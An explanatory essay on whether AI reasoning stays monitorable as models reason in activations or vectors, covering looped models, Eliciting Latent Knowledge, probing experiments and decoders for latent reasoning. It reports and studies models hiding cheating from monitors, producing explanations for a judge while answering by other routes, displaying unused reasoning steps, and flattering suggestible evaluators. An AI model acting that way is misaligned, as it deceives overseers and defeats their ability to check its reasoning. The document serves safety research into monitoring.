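The news alarmed many AI safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, responded with expletives. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that developers would keep adding recurrence until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations.

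Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and called for an industry-wide standard. According to Hashim, some critics object to any step, however small, that trades monitorability for performance, because it weakens the norm against doing so.

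Astral Codex Ten presents the case for Pachocki's reply. Developers have always added layers, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody treated this as a threat to monitoring. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has an effective depth of 180 (both numbers are guesses), whether the extra 60 come from loops or new layers makes no difference to monitoring. Loops are also less useful than new layers in one respect, because they reapply the same knowledge instead of giving the network room to store more.

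Looping also has practical limits. Each extra pass uses computing power that the developer could use for a longer chain of thought. Models learn to reason in words from the enormous amount of human text that shows people reasoning, but no comparable record exists of reasoning in activations.

The comparison with added layers holds at any given depth. But it does not show that depth will stay the same, because a developer can increase the number of passes without adding new layers to store and train. Depth also doesn't fully measure what a model can do without written reasoning. The institute's time horizon rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, although Pachocki's limit on depth applies to OpenAI's current frontier models generally. Better training may let a model do more with the same number of layers, and contaminated test problems could also explain part of the rise.

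A commenter on nostalgebraist's note holds the minority view that losing readable reasoning would matter little. The commenter regards text that looks like gibberish as harmless because it has a structure people could learn, and thinks work on monitoring chains of thought may even do harm by encouraging developers to align models to evaluations of their plans. That warning fits the evidence that training against a monitor can hide cheating. The commenter's view is less reassuring about activations, since people would first need a reliable way to read them.

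### What remains for the judge to read

More computation per written word gives a judge fewer places to catch an error or a bad intention. Suppose a line of reasoning needs a certain number of layers of processing, one after another, and the model writes an intermediate result whenever it runs out of depth. In this simplified picture, the number of intermediate results it must write is

(layers needed / depth, rounded up) − 1

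| Layers the reasoning needs | Intermediate results at depth 100 | Intermediate results at depth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the minimum a model must write, and real models often write more. Doubling the depth halves that minimum for long reasoning, which may still leave a judge enough to follow a complicated plan, but reduces it to zero for short reasoning. Deciding to follow a hint or please a grader may take very few steps, and chains of thought already tended to omit such considerations.

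The loss of readable reasoning affects training as well as monitoring. If a chain of thought is nearly empty, a judge has little to score apart from the result, so process feedback becomes a form of outcome feedback. A developer could reward longer explanations, but a model that doesn't need them to answer might write explanations for the judge and reach its answer some other way. Outside researchers may have even less to read. The UK institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks.

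Rewards for readability also become less informative as models gain control over their written reasoning. DeepSeek's language reward made its 7-billion-parameter model reason in a consistent language, at a time when models had little ability to vary their written reasoning independently of the task. Astra's description of the sunlit desk would receive the maximum score of 1 from the same reward because every word is English, even though it contains nothing about the question.

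## The diamond vault: when feedback cannot tell an honest translator from a good guesser

To score reasoning that a model doesn't write down, a judge would need a translation of the model's activations. Developers could train a translator, but they would first need a way to tell a correct translation from one that only sounds right.

### Translation by matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of small neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. The paper called this private language neuralese, a name some researchers now use for latent reasoning in general. In one game, the networks drive two cars that can't see each other and have to cross a junction without colliding. A person looking at the numbers can't tell whether the networks are sending the cars' exact positions or only signalling when the cars enter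 and leave the junction.

Translation software usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for neuralese. A simple alternative is to pair each vector with the phrase people use most often in the same situations, though a common phrase may be uninformative. Andreas and colleagues proposed instead that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They measured the mismatch between a message *z* and its translation *z*′ as

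*q*(*z*, *z*′) = average over contexts *c* of Σ *p*(*s* | *z*, *c*) × log( *p*(*s* | *z*, *c*) / *p*(*s* | *z*′, *c*) )

The sum runs over every situation *s* the speaker might be in, *c* is what the listener can already see, and *p*(*s* | *z*, *c*) is the probability a rational listener would assign to *s* after receiving *z*. The mismatch is zero when the two messages produce identical beliefs.

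Suppose a listener who receives a vector believes the other car is 80% likely to be in the junction and 20% likely to be approaching it. The phrase "in the middle" would produce beliefs of 75% and 25%, and "coming up" would produce 20% and 80% (these percentages are invented). The mismatches are about 0.007 and 0.83, so "in the middle" is the better translation.

A translation can lead to the right action and still be wrong. Andreas and colleagues imagine a game with three shapes in which the listener must pull one lever if the target is large and another if it is small. The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The target is a large hexagon. The one shape with few sides is also large, while the other shape with many sides is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" ensures that the listener pulls the right lever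 but makes it falsely believe the target has few sides. Belief matching chooses "many", but a translator trained on the listener's success would learn to say "few".

Accurate beliefs still lead to fairly good actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) on average, compared with one who shares the speaker's language. If *D* is 0.007, the average loss is at most about 0.12. If *D* is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof covers a simplified game with one message and one action.

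The researchers tested the method on three games, which involved colours, photographs of birds and the two cars. For the driving game, they recorded nearly 400 games between paid online workers to learn what people say in each situation. A simulated human listener then read a translated message and guessed which of two situations it came from. The listener was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with random phrases, 45% with the method based on common phrases and 77% with messages written by people. Belief matching also beat both alternatives on colours and birds.

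The method requires a record of the situations that produced each vector and of what people say in the same situations. This is easy to collect for two colours or a road junction. If a vector represents something people can't observe, there is no human description to match it with. The games also leave out the speaker's intentions. A request for secure code might produce one vector that leads to careful work and another that leads to sabotage. If the translator has access only to the request, it will give both vectors the same translation.

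### The vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered situations that people can't observe. Their main example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program runs many plans through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

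Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another replaces it with a fake or puts a false picture in front of the camera, and the predicted videos could look identical. But to predict the video correctly when the plan involves a fake, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully when the plans are too complicated for people to check. Christiano and colleagues call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

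Two different reporters would do well in this training. The honest translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

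| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can a person check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the camera with a crude photograph | Obvious photograph of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

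The reporters earn the same reward in the first three cases. They differ only in the fourth, which the developers leave out of training because they can't label it reliably. Including it by mistake would favor the human simulator, because a deceived person would label it "yes". If 5 of 1,000 training labels were wrong in this way, the human simulator would match all 1,000 and the honest translator only 995.

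Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. Someone tampers with the vault using number 9, then labels the result knowing exactly what they did. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would now lose reward. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 would still do as well as the honest translator, and would fail later, when the AI's plan used a weakness that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues argue that even AI assistants that improve human understanding might not close this gap, because training a network to predict something can take fewer resources than training one to explain it.

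In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a theorem. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, any model that performs optimally in training must predict the engineer's labels, including the wrong ones. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtler bugs later, the model may learn either to find bugs or to predict what the engineer would say.

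This second result assumes that training doesn't favour any model over another that performs equally well. Real training does, for example by tending towards simpler patterns, and the theorem doesn't show which kind of reporter such tendencies favour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables, so the theorem doesn't cover concepts that people lack.

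Honest answers can also be false. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. They show that a sufficiently capable model with enough information would be truthful whenever it was honest, but a weaker model may honestly give a false answer.

### Two attempts to favour the honest translator

Developers could change training to favour the honest translator even when both reporters give the same answers. One option is to penalise complexity, so that training selects the simpler reporter. The human simulator seems to need a complete model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only to find each human concept in the predictor's activations.

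Christiano and colleagues reply that translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's picture of the world moves further from ours. Counting the people in a room is simple if the predictor represents people, but hard if it represents only atoms. Simulating a person takes the same amount of machinery in both cases. With invented sizes, the comparison might look like this:

| | Predictor represents objects | Predictor represents atoms |
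|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the honest translator | 10 | 200 |
| Complexity of the human simulator | 100 | 100 |

The penalty selects the honest translator for the first predictor and the human simulator for the second. More capable predictors may tend to resemble the second, and their plans will be the hardest for people to check.

Another option is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind the same false picture on two nights, and on the second night the picture slips. The human simulator reports tampering only on the second night. A judge who compared the two nights could ask why two similar plans had such different results.

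A dishonest reporter could avoid this by choosing answers that form a consistent story. It might blame the slipped picture on an unrelated camera fault. How hard such a story is to invent depends mainly on what people can check, so with a large enough predictor, inventing one could be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still make honesty the easiest strategy. But consistency alone is weak evidence of truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that five people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on a task where language models far outperform people.

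These counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, but give little evidence of how often they would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works whatever the network learns, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they found one plausible case that defeated it. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

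Researchers can test how real networks generalise by using questions whose answers they know but withhold from training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 14 = 47 true and 23 + 14 = 37 false.

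The reporter in this experiment was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob. Alice's answers were correct, so in training a probe could succeed by detecting either the truth or what the model was about to say, and only the test with Bob separated the two.

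They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found a similar effect in Mamba, which has a different architecture, with probes scoring above 0.70.

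Honest reporting therefore often emerged without any labels from the deceptive cases. However, probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's false output, so the result depended on which layer the researchers chose. The task was also easier than the vault because each model had been trained to give correct answers for Alice, so the truth was already available in a form that a simple probe could find.

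Mallen and colleagues also tested a consistency check, which looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, compared with 75% for the best method. Because it needs almost no labels, they also trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, but then it recovered only 15%. Still, probes trained this way rarely copied the model's false output, which gives the idea some support.

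In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too favourable because truth was usually the most prominent difference between the examples. They built harder tests for methods that learn from easy questions and for methods that use no labels. In one, a method had to choose the correct solution to a school maths problem after the researchers had added a note saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, it had to classify political statements as factually correct or incorrect.

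None of the methods performed reliably. The added agreement made them worse at identifying correct solutions, and on the political statements most of them detected political leaning instead of truth. Combining methods helped only partly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows the same limit in a deliberately impossible task. Its researchers preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, and a method that searches for consistent labels couldn't find this preference because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with a poem's quality.

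These results suggest that a reporter trained on easy questions learns whichever prominent pattern fits the labels. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, that pattern was often the truth. In the vault, it could also be what people believe, which Canavan and colleagues list among the features that may be more prominent to a model than truth. Models train on so much human writing that they have plenty of opportunity to learn what people believe. The same ambiguity arises for decoders that translate the activations of real language models if people reward them for translations that seem right.

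In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which each prompt stated. The researchers then tested the model with a description, never used in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

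The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. That average covers nine training runs with very different results. The model learned to use the descriptions in only six of them and kept approving wrong answers in the other three. The method also relies on the model interpreting the new description as intended. For one-digit sums, an evaluator who can't be swayed is one who knows the right answer. In the vault, the same words could describe someone who knows where the diamond is or someone who studies the video with perfect care, and the training cases would be consistent with both readings.

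## Decoding models that reason in vectors

School arithmetic is an easier test of translation than the imaginary diamond vault, where a reporter has to describe events that nobody can check. With arithmetic, researchers know the steps of a correct solution and can look for them in a model's activations. Several teams have built small language models that work through such problems in vectors instead of words. Some of these vectors are fairly easy to read, probably because the models learned to reason from written solutions.

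### How Coconut works

An ordinary language model converts the output of its last layer, called the hidden state, into a token, and only that token is fed back as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips this conversion and feeds back the hidden state itself. A marker after the question starts this latent mode. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker ends it, and the model writes its answer in words.

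The model first learns to write out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with vectors, starting from the beginning. Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. With two vectors per step, as in the arithmetic experiments, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
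| 1 | 2 vectors, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | 4 vectors, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | 6 vectors, answer 70 |

At each stage, training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text. The first two vectors have to help with that prediction, and the number 30 is useful for it, but they don't have to represent the full step "10 × 3 = 30". Hao and colleagues point out that the model could therefore learn a better representation of a step than the written one.

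"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tested its method, Coconut, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 solved 16.5% of school maths problems when it answered directly, 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with written steps. Coconut training replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. When the model was trained on the final form from the start, it solved only 14.4%, so it needed written reasoning to learn how to use the vectors.

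### Several next steps in one vector

Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut on logic puzzles that require a search. Suppose Alex is both a B and a C, every B is a D, every C is an E, and every E is an F. The question is whether Alex is an F or a G. A model that reasons in words has to name B or C before working out which one leads to the answer. If it names B, it reaches a dead end at D. At dead ends like this, models trained on written reasoning often added a link that wasn't in the puzzle.

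A vector can give weight to both options. With invented weights, the search might go like this:

| | Candidates |
|---|---|
| After the first vector | B 0.55, C 0.45 |
| After the second vector | D 0.10, E 0.90 |

This is a breadth-first search, which follows every branch one link at a time. A vector can hold this search because it can carry far more information than a word. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares how much each can carry. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 numbers, so even one reliable bit in each would give 768 bits.

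A judge who saw only the leading candidate after each vector would read "Alex is a B. Alex is an E," which looks like an invalid jump even though the search was sound. "Alex is a C" would match the correct solution but hide that the model initially ranked B first. An accurate sentence would be "Alex is a B and a C, and B looks slightly more promising." One sentence can describe a vector that encodes two options, but it would omit most of the options in a vector that encoded dozens.

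In one example, Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one vector and made it continue in words. The most likely of four categories was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, the most likely category was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. The puzzle linked "rorpus" to "grimpus", not to "lempus". They interpret this as a breadth-first search. But any language model spreads its probability over several words when it is unsure, so the figures don't prove that the vector was following several paths.

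Coconut solved 97.0% of these puzzles, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. However, a model trained in the same stages without any vectors solved 95.5%.

### Whether the models need their vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) investigated this more closely in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, using Coconut and a second method, CODI, which trains a model to reason both in words and in vectors and aligns the hidden states of the two at a key token. They applied each method to GPT-2 and to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained separate models for arithmetic and for two sets of logic puzzles. Each model used six vectors.

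They first ended the latent mode early and checked whether the answer changed. On the logic puzzles, the models had usually settled on their final answer before computing any vectors, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps to settle on theirs. A model can also solve every puzzle in one of the sets with a shortcut, by moving to the category with the most outgoing links. The vectors mattered on arithmetic, where GPT-2 with Coconut needed 69% of them on average before its answer stopped changing, and Llama with Coconut needed 23%.

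Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, in words or through vectors, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, vectors gave almost no advantage over answering directly. The results for arithmetic were:

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| Llama, Coconut | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% |
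| GPT-2, CODI | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama, CODI | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% |

Vectors clearly helped only one of the four. For Llama with CODI, an earlier experiment found a gain of about five points and this one found a small loss, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A judge could therefore find a perfectly readable step in a vector even though the model doesn't need that step.

### Recovering the written steps

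Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps only in the arithmetic models, since those used their vectors. They ran each vector through the part of the model that normally turns hidden states into token probabilities, and kept the ten most likely tokens. In Carmen's problem, these included 3 and 10 for the first vector, 30 for the next, 5 and 8 for a later one, 40 for the one after that, and 70 for the last.

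For 1,194 problems, a program worked backwards from the final answer of a known solution, checking that the numbers used in each step appeared before the step's result. The program ignored the operators because the vectors rarely showed whether the model was adding or multiplying.

The program found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. These figures count any number in the question as found, even if it doesn't appear in a vector. Without that allowance, the rate was 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut but 8% to 17% for the other three models. Most of the models therefore stored their intermediate results, such as 30 and 40, but not the numbers that went into them. The program also found longer solutions less often. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

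Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether ten tokens per vector are enough to match almost anything by chance. They searched for solutions to other problems of the same length and, even with five attempts per problem, found one only 2% to 8% of the time.

The program also found a correct solution behind 24% to 36% of wrong answers, but an incorrect solution was usually more prominent. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The model correctly calculated 40 but added it to 100 and answered 140. The correct answer, 60, was among the top tokens but ranked lower. Someone reading this vector could see the model's mistake.

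### Checking a trace without the solution

When a problem is new, a judge has no known solution to look for in the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised a second method, which takes the most likely whole number in each vector as the result of a step. A program lists the sums that could have produced that number from the numbers in the question and the earlier vectors. It then changes a number in the question and checks, for each sum, whether the vector changes as it should if the model had used that sum.

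In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number awarded is 10 times what they have together. Decoding one vector gave 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Number in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

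Only 22 − 5 fits all three results. The program then found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completed the solution.

For GPT-2 with Coconut, this method produced a verified trace for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. The other models did worse. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the rate for correct answers across all four models as "nearly a majority". They used only 460 problems, chosen because every number in a problem was distinct and fitted into a single token.

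They suggest that a model may skip steps when it gets a problem wrong, which makes miscalculation more likely. The method also contributes to the difference because it considers only correct arithmetic. If a model calculates 22 − 5 as 18, the program can't verify that step. A model that barely understands a problem may also respond unpredictably when the numbers change.

### Rewarding readable vectors

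The method verifies traces more often for correct answers than for wrong ones, which could be useful where nobody knows the answer. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems, and the method verifies traces for 32 of the 40 correct answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Keeping only the 47 answers with verified traces would raise the share that is correct from 40% to 68%.

Using the same check as a reward would be riskier, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not try it. It would reward the 15 wrong answers whose reasoning was readable. Bailey's problem shows how this could happen, because 100 + 40 = 140 is valid arithmetic applied to the wrong question. The reward would also penalise sound reasoning that the method can't read, because the method considers only steps that combine two or three numbers from the question or the earlier vectors. If a model takes 30% of 120 in one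 step, the method can't recognise this unless 100 is also among those numbers. Training might teach a model to use simpler steps even where its own were better.

The model could also learn to display steps that it doesn't use. The test checks that changing the question changes the vector, but not whether changing the vector changes the answer. A model could work out its answer elsewhere in the network and still fill its vectors with matching numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an earlier experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues altered activations in a CODI model and found that it needed its intermediate results. Nobody had rewarded that model for readable vectors, so a developer who added such a reward would have to repeat the experiment throughout training.

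### Tying vectors to text during training

Another approach uses text during training to shape the vectors, so that each one corresponds to a known reasoning step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, *SIM-CoT*, to make training more stable. When they increased the number of vectors in Coconut from one to four, its accuracy generally improved, but with five it collapsed, at worst to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and represented mostly numbers, with almost no information about operators.

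Their solution adds a decoder during training. It reads one vector at a time and tries to write the corresponding step of a known solution. The model and the decoder learn together to reduce

loss = *a* × step loss + *b* × answer loss

where *a* and *b* set the importance of each part. The step loss is the sum of −log *p* over every token in the written steps, and *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to that token based on the vector and the earlier tokens in the step. If the decoder gives "10 × 3 = 30" a total probability of 0.9, the step loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.05, the loss is about 3. The training algorithm adjusts the model as well as the decoder, so the vectors themselves become easier to decode. Developers can remove the decoder afterwards or keep it to read the vectors.

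With the decoder, training remained stable at 8 and 16 vectors. Accuracy on school maths problems also improved:

| Model | Without the decoder | With the decoder | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

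Reasoning in vectors beat written steps only on GPT-2, and the largest model was still well behind.

Chen and colleagues separated the effects of the stages and the decoder, also on GPT-2:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 18.7% |
| Vectors and decoder, no stages | 18.2% |
| Vectors and stages | 31.2% |
| Vectors and stages, each vector pulled towards the average embedding of its step | 23.2% |
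| Vectors, stages and decoder | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an input token. Forcing the reasoning vectors to resemble embeddings reduced accuracy, while requiring only that a decoder could recover the reasoning step improved it. When Chen and colleagues trained on final answers alone, most of the training signal reached the first vector and little reached the later ones.

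They then froze the trained models and taught a new decoder to recover the written steps from each model's vectors. The information that a vector *L* carries about a step *S* is

*I*(*L*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *L*)

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the step beforehand and *H*(*S* | *L*) is what remains once the vector is known. The decoder's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss shows that the vector carries a lot of information about the step. Models with lower losses also solved more problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's vectors must be decodable for it to perform well.

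If that were true in general, developers would have a commercial reason to keep latent reasoning readable. But the evidence comes from one small model on one kind of task, and every method that worked used written solutions in training. A model could solve the problems in a different valid way and still do badly on this measure, because the decoder checks only for the steps in those solutions.

Decoders like these avoid part of the vault problem. The one in *SIM-CoT* isn't given the question, so it can't infer the step a person would expect next and has to get the numbers it writes from the vector. But training ensures only that the vector contains the written step, and a vector with 768 numbers has room for other considerations that the decoder never learned to output.

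The decoder may also read something that the rest of the model does not use. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) tried a similar decoder in a model that repeats some of its layers, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. The paper notes that with this decoder, training on the written steps no longer acts directly on the part of the model that writes the answer.

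### Reasoning in invented tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) had a model reason in separate tokens that are not ordinary language. They added 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, with names such as A, F and BB, and let it write up to 128 of them before its answer. In their illustration, the model reasons about a car journey by writing "C AE F A BB D" and a few more of these tokens, then gives the distance.

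The tokens mean nothing at first, so training starts from written reasoning:

1. The model reads a question, a written chain of thought and a sequence of new tokens, then learns to predict the answer. While predicting it, the model can use the question and the new tokens but not the written chain, so anything useful in the chain has to pass through the tokens.
2. The model learns to produce the tokens from the question alone.
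3. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning favours token sequences that lead to good responses, as scored by OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b.

On a set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using the new tokens reached 90.8% accuracy with an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the response. The same model trained to reason in words reached 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. The model using the new tokens reached 82.0% when it was trained with reinforcement learning but without a warm-up from written reasoning.

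Ramji and colleagues do not translate the tokens. Shuffling the tokens cut accuracy by about eight points, so their order matters, and the model uses some of them far more often than others. Ramji and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the tokens to monitor the model, and a fixed set of 64 symbols is easier to record and count than vectors. But the activations behind each token also influence the answer, so even a translation of every token might miss part of the reasoning. For now, a judge can score only the response, as gpt-oss-20b did in training.

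### Judges that read vectors directly

A developer could skip translation and train a judge to score the vectors directly. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) does this with a small network that reads a sequence of vectors and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. In training, every position in a sequence that leads to a correct answer gets the label 1, even if that position contains a mistake, and every position in other sequences gets 0. The judge therefore learns to score intermediate reasoning only from whether the final answer was correct.

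*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that activations contain usable reward signals in both the latent reasoning model Huginn-3.5B and ordinary language models. Reading these signals from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took at most 0.016 seconds per problem, while the model took 3 to 22 seconds to produce its response. The paper doesn't claim that judges that read activations are better than judges that read text.

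*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) uses a reward that needs no trained judge. The reward converts each vector into token probabilities and is higher when these become more concentrated from one vector to the next. Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give an uncertainty of 2 bits, while one at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give about 0.24 bits. Growing confidence often accompanies good reasoning, but a model that became steadily more certain of a wrong answer would score just as well.

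These methods don't translate the vectors, so they can't make translation errors, but they also give a person no reasoning to check. A developer who trained a model on such a score would need problems with known answers to tell whether the model was reasoning better or had only learned to produce vectors that score well.

### Why these models may be unusually easy to read

The models in these experiments have between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, and most solve problems with a few known steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may depend on training with written solutions, and that their method might fail on models that learn latent reasoning from the start. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues on a model that repeats its layers, where converting activations into tokens became less informative with more repetitions.

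So far, training on answers alone has mostly failed to teach these small models to reason in vectors. Developers have had to start from written solutions, which for the arithmetic problems came mostly from GPT-4, and this may be why the vectors contain readable steps. If someone finds a way to train this kind of reasoning from answers alone, there will be less reason to expect readable steps in the vectors.

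Checking a trace without a reference solution is possible only for certain tasks. The reasoning has to break into steps, each with one definite result, and use a small set of known operations. Each step also has to depend on something in the question that a researcher can change. A forecast of a policy's effects rarely meets these conditions, because it draws on knowledge that isn't in the question, and changing one fact may reasonably alter several steps at once.

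## Natural language autoencoders: turning activations into text

The decoders for small latent reasoning models were trained on written maths solutions. Nobody has a matching text for the activations of a large model when it chooses a rhyme or represents a prompt as a likely test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder trained at Anthropic without any such text. The researchers scored each of the decoder's descriptions by how well a second model could rebuild the original activation from it.

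### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study, the target. One copy, the verbaliser, is the decoder. The other, the reconstructor, turns descriptions back into activations. Each training step works as follows:

1. The target reads some text, and a program records its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
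2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes several descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing the original text or activation, and produces a list of numbers.
4. The training algorithm rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to match more closely next time.

The target itself never changes. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

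error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect match gives 1, and guessing the average gives 0. With invented errors of 0.15 and 0.50, the fraction would be 0.7.

This objective does not require the text to be readable English. When the verbaliser and reconstructor both started without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some runs its text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to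 produce the activations from the descriptions. This training raised the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable.

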